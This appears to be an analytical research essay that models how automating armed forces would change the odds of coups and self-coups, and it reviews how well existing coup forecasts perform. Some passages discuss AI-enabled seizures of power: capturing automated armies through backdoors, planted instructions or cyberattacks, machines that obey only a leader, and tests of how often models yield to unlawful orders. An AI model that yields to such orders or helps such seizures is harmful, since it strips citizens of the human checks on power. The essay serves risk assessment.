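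In the structural model that Baker and colleagues fitted, coup attempts depend only on the benefit of a coup, so the model would misrepresent this change. If plotters in the example also ignored their odds of success, attempts would be equally common in all three rows, and the success rate would move from 19% to 33% or to 9%. The fitted model can therefore show automation changing the outcome of coups, but not causing more of them, unless machines also raise the benefit.

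In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, automation might increase the gain from a successful coup, because the economy is a richer prize and a winner who can govern with machines has fewer supporters to reward. If that gain (B) rises from one to three times the loss from failure (C), plotters will launch at a 25% chance of success instead of 50%. Attempts then become more common, and the danger grows even though a smaller share of them succeed.

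Automation can also leave officers with less to lose by attempting a coup. Suppose an officer's present post is worth 6 to him, and he would get a position worth 10 if a coup succeeded and nothing if it failed. He needs a 60% chance of success to try. If he learns that machines will soon take over his unit, and his post is now worth only 3, he will try at 30%. He also knows that he will have no troops to lead once the machines arrive. A leader who automates his army may therefore be in most danger between the announcement and the delivery, when officers have less reason to be loyal but still command troops. De Bruin warns that new security forces can provoke a resentful army, which suggests that this worry is realistic, though her evidence comes from human rivals.

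### A self-coup and an outside coup compared

Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* describes how human soldiers can be disloyal to a ruler by staging a coup or by declining to defend him against an uprising or a rebellion. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions, treats such disloyalty as a check on governments and argues that automating the security forces would weaken it. Machines that obey only the leader would remove both options in the posts they hold.

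Suppose such machines hold 40% of the coercive weight, b = k, and everyone knows the leader controls the machines. An outside coup here means an attack on the leader by other members of the state. To make the two kinds of seizure comparable, both face a required share of 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and both sets of plotters launch only if they have at least a 50% chance of success. In the veto-player row, one model holds four of the eight posts and does what the leader wants with probability 0.99.

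| | Outside coup | Self-coup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| θ*, before and after automation | 0.5 → 0.3 | 0.5 → 0.7 |
| Chance of success in the global game | 31% → 7% | 31% → 69% |
| Chance of success in the veto-player model | 17% → 0.4% | 17% → 41% |
| Launched, on the global-game odds? | No → no | No → yes |

Both models predict a change in the same direction, but of different sizes. The equations for a coup and a self-coup are the same except for which side the machines take. Standard coup data sets leave out self-coups, so they would show a state with automated posts as safer than before, or as unchanged if it had no coup attempts to begin with.

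The comparison probably understates a self-coup's chance of success without machines. More than four in five self-coups attempted by elected leaders have succeeded, perhaps because a leader needs fewer people to join him actively. If the required share is 0.4 instead of 0.6, the chance of success rises from 69% to 93%. The machines then add less because the chance is already high.

The chance of success a leader needs before launching depends on what he would lose. A president with years left in office, whose lawful position is worth 8 out of a possible 10, needs an 80% chance, so he would not launch even at the 69% chance he has with machines. A president about to leave office, whose position is worth 2, needs only a 20% chance and would have launched at the 31% he had without machines. Automation changes the decision only for leaders whose position is worth between 3.1 and 6.9.

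The outside coup looks hopeless in the table only because the leader keeps control of the machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists several ways others could take over an automated army, including backdoors, instructions planted by insiders, and cyberattacks. Officers who obtained the credentials this way would control the machines. If the other officers knew this, the threshold would be 0.7 and the chance of success 69%.

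Suppose there is a 10% chance that the plotters have the credentials. Averaging over both possibilities gives a 13% chance of success, well below the 31% without machines. But plotters generally know whether they have the credentials, and if they need at least a 50% chance of success to launch, they will move only when they have them. Outside coups against this leader would therefore be rare, but about 70% of those attempted would succeed, far above the 13% average.

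In the model by Boleslavsky and colleagues, citizens can protest after a coup to bring the ruler back, as crowds helped to do in Turkey in 2016. If citizens are sure that he was a good ruler, their chance of success is (1 − t)g, where t is the share of citizens who have to turn out and g is a protester's personal gain from taking part in a successful protest, on a scale where the cost of protesting lies between 0 and 1. If t is 0.5 and g is 0.8, they restore him 40% of the time, which reduces the plotters' chance of success from 69% to 41%, too low for them to launch the coup. If the captured machines can control the streets well enough to raise t to 0.9, the protest succeeds only 8% of the time. The plotters' chance is then 64%, and they go ahead.

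## Are the resulting probabilities good enough to use?

A coup forecast is usable if people who act on it would do better than people who act on the historical average. It must be calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as its probabilities imply. If a forecaster gives each of 100 countries a 5% chance of a coup attempt, about five of them should have one. But a forecaster who gave every country the average rate would also be well calibrated, without helping anyone decide which countries to watch. A useful forecast must also discriminate, by giving higher probabilities to the countries where coups then happen.

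The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case with a coup above a randomly chosen case without one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Because the AUC depends only on the ranking, tripling every probability would leave it unchanged, and a high AUC is no evidence of calibration. The Brier score reflects both discrimination and calibration. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Differences in Brier score look small for rare events. If successful coups occur in 3.5% of country-years, always forecasting 3.5% scores 0.034 and always forecasting zero scores 0.035.

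A probability for an automated state should also stay roughly the same when the forecaster swaps one reasonable assumption for another. The question has to be precise enough that people who disagree about politics would agree on the answer. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa in the next six months?* is that precise. Its rules count one takeover as a coup even though the US government declined to use that label, which would have halted security assistance. When an elite army unit seized power in Madagascar in 2025, the question resolved as yes. The crowd's final forecast had been 28%, for a Brier score of 0.52. This one result doesn't show that the crowd was wrong, since events given a 28% chance should happen 28% of the time.

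### How well do existing coup forecasts do?

*Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) reports some of the most detailed scores. It forecasts any removal of a leader that breaks the state's own rules, whether by coup, revolt or assassination. There were 45 such removals between March 2001 and March 2014, and about 35% of them were classic military coups. The forecast combines seven models, each built around one theme, such as protest or trouble in neighbouring countries. Each model separately estimates whether a country is at risk at all and when a removal is likely to happen.

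On months not used to fit it, the combined model had an AUC of 0.839. Only eight of those months had an event, compared with 3,764 that did not. A rough calculation gives a standard error of about 0.09, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.67 to nearly 1. Grouping the months into years raised the AUC to 0.959.

The model classified 99.2% of the held-out months correctly, but always predicting no event would have been right 99.8% of the time. Accuracy is therefore almost meaningless for rare events unless we know how many cases had no event. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues report over 80% accuracy two years ahead in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, which isn't necessarily worse than 99.2%. Recall and precision are more informative. Beger and colleagues estimate that their model flags about a quarter of the irregular changes, and that about half of its flags fall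 within six months of one.

Their best-known success was Thailand, where the army took power on 22 May 2014. Beger wrote that day that Thailand had been fourth out of 168 countries on the team's list for April to September. The paper ranks it fifth, at 6%. A reader of Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014) pointed out that the forecast also implied a 91% chance of no irregular change. Beger agreed and replied that these events are very rare. The high ranking and the low probability can therefore both be right.

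The probabilities have changed a lot between editions. Ukraine led the 2014 list at 28%. The team then added data from the 1990s, and the highest probability for the first half of 2015 was 5.8%, for Burkina Faso, according to Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015). Presumably both events and the new data contributed to the drop. *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes* (Ward and Beger, 2017) nonetheless reports that the models were highly accurate on data not used to fit them.

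Calibration looks weaker than ranking. In *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, Ward and Beger (2017) estimated the probability of a coup attempt in each of 161 countries, with Burundi highest at 12%. The probabilities added up to about five attempts, which they called "probably on the high side" because there had been only two to four a year since 2001. They had fitted the models largely to decades when coups were more common. A forecaster could correct for this by scaling every probability down, which wouldn't change the ranking.

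*Taking stock of the risk of coups d’etat in 2017* (Predictive Heuristics, 2017) reports that a model of coup attempts alone was more accurate than one that added up separate risks of success and failure. But the risk of an attempt then no longer equalled the sum of the risks of success and failure. Anyone who wants P(A) and P(S | A) from the same model may have to accept a similar loss of accuracy.

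CoupCast has the strongest reputation, but its account of itself gives no measure of accuracy to support it. The NGO One Earth Future created it to forecast coups with machine learning, and The Economist's *How to predict a coup* called it perhaps the most rigorous forecast of its kind. The original estimates stop in August 2021. The project moved to the University of Central Florida that December, and its staff later planned a relaunch for spring 2025.

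In *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, students at the London School of Economics tested two models on 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. Military influence in government was the strongest predictor, more than six times as important as the next. The models flagged Burkina Faso before its 2022 coups but missed the storming of the US Capitol in 2021 and of Brazil's government buildings in 2023. The students call the result a screening tool rather than a forecast, and give no AUC or Brier score.

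That description seems right, because their numbers are too high to be yearly probabilities. They describe Haiti's 0.3 in 2024 as relatively low. If 20 of the 150 countries had a true risk of 0.3, we would expect six coups a year from those 20 alone. The more useful signal was that Haiti's score had risen well above its past average weeks before what they count as a coup.

Forecasters don't agree on the inputs either. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, tested 66 proposed causes in over three million combinations, using monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence stood out. LSE's students also find that recent coups matter, but growth is a weak predictor in their models. The periods and methods differ, so both results could be correct. Neither study shows how well the causes it identified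 would predict next year's coups.

### Has anyone tested the theory this way?

No one appears to have scored a coordination or veto-player model of coups on held-out data. Baker and colleagues report only how well their model fits the data they used to estimate it. The version without country traits matches historical frequencies automatically, because they chose two numbers to reproduce two averages. Choulis and colleagues did test mechanization on held-out data, but they used a reduced-form model with a variable for tanks, and theories other than Singh's could explain why that variable improved the predictions.

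Someone could easily test this by fitting the model of Baker and colleagues to the years before 2000, forecasting the years after, and comparing its Brier score with that of an ordinary statistical model given the same country traits. The scores for predicting coup attempts would probably differ little, because that part of their model is already an ordinary regression on those traits. The theory could improve only the forecasts of whether an attempt succeeds, and there are few cases on which to test those.

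### The number that matters most

The chance that an attempt succeeds also depends on τ, the standard deviation of regime strength around its predicted value. Baker and colleagues set τ to 1 without estimating it. The table keeps average regime strength at their value of 0.4 and uses the three thresholds for a state with no machines, or with machines that hold 40% of the coercive weight. All the figures are illustrative.

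| τ | Defenders control the machines (θ* = 0.3) | No machines (θ* = 0.5) | Plotters control the machines (θ* = 0.7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 46% | 54% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 58% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 69% | 93% |

With τ at 1, it hardly matters who controls the machines. With τ at 0.2, it nearly decides the outcome.

Past coups barely help us choose between these rows. If b = k, the threshold without machines is 0.5, and the model matches the historical success rate of 44.8% with either an average strength of 0.63 and τ = 1 or an average strength of 0.53 and τ = 0.2. If plotters then gain control of machines with 40% of the weight, their chance of success rises to 53% in the first version and 81% in the second.

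In principle, the record could narrow this down. If coups succeeded much more often where participants had more to gain, τ would have to be small. But Baker and colleagues can infer those gains only from how often attempts occur.

### What the historical record leaves out

There have been no coups in automated states, so we can't use past cases to estimate the automated share, the controller or shared failure. Existing forecasts have no variables that could stand in for these. The 2020 forecast described in Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?*, for example, uses data on rulers, ethnic groups, institutions, infant mortality, and phone and internet use.

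This could make them misleading for the states most likely to automate. Ward and Beger put the risk of a coup attempt in the United States in 2017 at about 2%, and explain that the figure reflects infant mortality, which is higher there than in other developed countries. If a government automated its army while infant mortality fell, the coup risk estimated by a model like theirs could fall too.

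Forecasting a seizure by three or four people with powerful AI requires extrapolating even further from the data. The record cannot show how often such a small group would try if it no longer needed anyone else.

Forecasting further ahead makes the problem worse. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) reports that experts in an earlier study had trouble beating simple base rates for leader turnover, and that their accuracy fell the further ahead they looked. That study had no data on whether forecasts beyond three to five years are futile, so there is little evidence for or against a forecast for the 2030s.

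New evidence will also come slowly. A forecaster would need roughly 300 state-years of observation, such as 30 automated states watched for a decade, to tell a yearly risk of 1% from one of 3% with about a one in ten chance of error either way. If ten automated states went ten years without a seizure of power, a yearly risk of almost 3% would still be consistent with the record.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that coups should be hard to predict because leaders act when they can see one coming. Their model of coups in 162 countries explains only 3.4% of the variation, leaving aside permanent differences between countries. This is weak support for their argument, because models of rare events tend to explain little of the variation. For example, if 10% of country-years carried a 12% risk of a coup and the rest carried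 a 2.5% risk, someone who knew every risk exactly would still explain only 2.4% of the variation.

Their better evidence is that leaders tended to narrow the group they depended on when the estimated risk of a coup was high, especially in regimes between autocracy and democracy. A forecast of high risk may therefore be correct when made even if no coup follows, because the ruler may have purged the plotters. In an automated state, he might respond by replacing more of his guards with machines, which would change the forecast's inputs.

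### What the models are still good for

Some conclusions hold despite the uncertainty about τ. In every row of the table, plotters do best when they control the machines and worst when the defenders do. If τ is the same for all states, its value does not affect their ranking, because the chance of success always rises with θ* − z. A forecaster could therefore use the model to judge which of two automated states is easier to seize, even though neither probability is reliable.

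The models can also set upper limits on the risk. A successful seizure can't be more likely than an attempt, so if there is good evidence that attempts will occur in at most 1% of years, the yearly risk is at most 1%, whatever the machines do. In the veto-player model, a seizure also can't be more likely to succeed than the least willing player is to acquiesce.

The models are probably best used for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of a seizure of power if machines hold a given share of the posts and a given person controls the machines. The forecaster then doesn't have to predict how fast governments will automate, and can start from a historical success rate and use the model only to estimate how much machines would change it.

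### A specimen forecast

The following forecast illustrates the method and is not a published estimate. It concerns whether a self-coup would succeed if a leader attempted one between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036, in a state where machines that only he can command hold 30% to 50% of the armed posts in the capital.

A post counts as held by a machine if no human operator could stop the machine by refusing to cooperate. Every January, three coders independently assess the share of each state's posts that machines hold, before anyone knows whether a self-coup attempt will follow. An attempt counts as successful if, seven days after it begins, the leader is still in office and his illegal measures are still in force.

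Let S₀ be the success rate without machines, r the officers' b/(b + k), and q the chance that the machines obey. If they don't obey, they do nothing, and officers see this before choosing sides. Leader-controlled machines raise the threshold by α(1 − r), so the forecast is

P = q × Φ(Φ⁻¹(S₀) + α(1 − r)/τ) + (1 − q) × S₀.

| Input | Central value | Range | Forecast across that range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
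| Success rate without machines (S₀) | 80% | 65–90% | 77–95% |
| Spread of regime strength (τ) | 0.5 | 0.2–1 | 95–85% |
| Automated share (α) | 0.4 | 0.3–0.5 | 87–90% |
| Officers' threshold (r) | 0.5 | 0.4–0.6 | 90–87% |
| Chance that the machines obey (q) | 0.9 | 0.7–0.99 | 86–89% |

The central forecast is 88%. It falls to 68% if every input takes its least favourable value for the leader, and rises above 99% if every input takes its most favourable. The forecast should be reported with this range, which covers only uncertainty about the inputs and assumes that the model is right.

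The central estimate of 80% comes from Chin and Wright's success rate for self-coups by elected leaders. This input matters most to the forecast, ahead of τ. Researchers could narrow the forecast more by coding the outcomes of the 147 self-coups that Goldsmith verified than by measuring the machines more precisely.

To score the forecast, coders would look for qualifying attempts in the Cline Center's registry, which includes self-coups, and apply the seven-day rule. If they find none, the forecast is void. If an attempt succeeds, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.014, compared with 0.04 for an 80% forecast made without considering the machines. If it fails, the forecast gets 0.77 and the 80% forecast gets 0.64.

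It would take a very long time for these scores to show whether the adjustment for machines helps. Even if 88% were exactly right, we would need about 260 attempts to reliably tell it from 80%, far more than the 46 that Chin and Wright found.

### What could be measured now

Forecasters can learn more, and sooner, by measuring the inputs directly.

| Indicator | What it would inform |
| --- | --- |
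| Share of armed posts in the capital where no human operator could refuse | Automated share (α) |
| Number of people who can issue, change or revoke the machines' credentials, and who can dismiss them | Controller |
| How often a model refuses an unlawful order on the first try, and after 100 tries by someone with a private copy | Chance that the machines obey (q) |
| How often different models in state posts give way to the same order | Shared failure |
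| Time an official outside the leader's control needs to switch the machines off | Whether veto players can act before a seizure is complete |
| Purges, new guard units and sudden changes to the chain of command | How much danger the ruler sees |

Researchers outside government could start with the refusal tests because they can run those on commercial models, though a version built for the armed forces may behave differently. They may be able to identify some of the suppliers, and who can change the systems, from contracts and procurement rules. Governments are likely to keep the automated share of a palace guard secret, so outsiders would have to estimate it as a range from purchases, parades and staffing.
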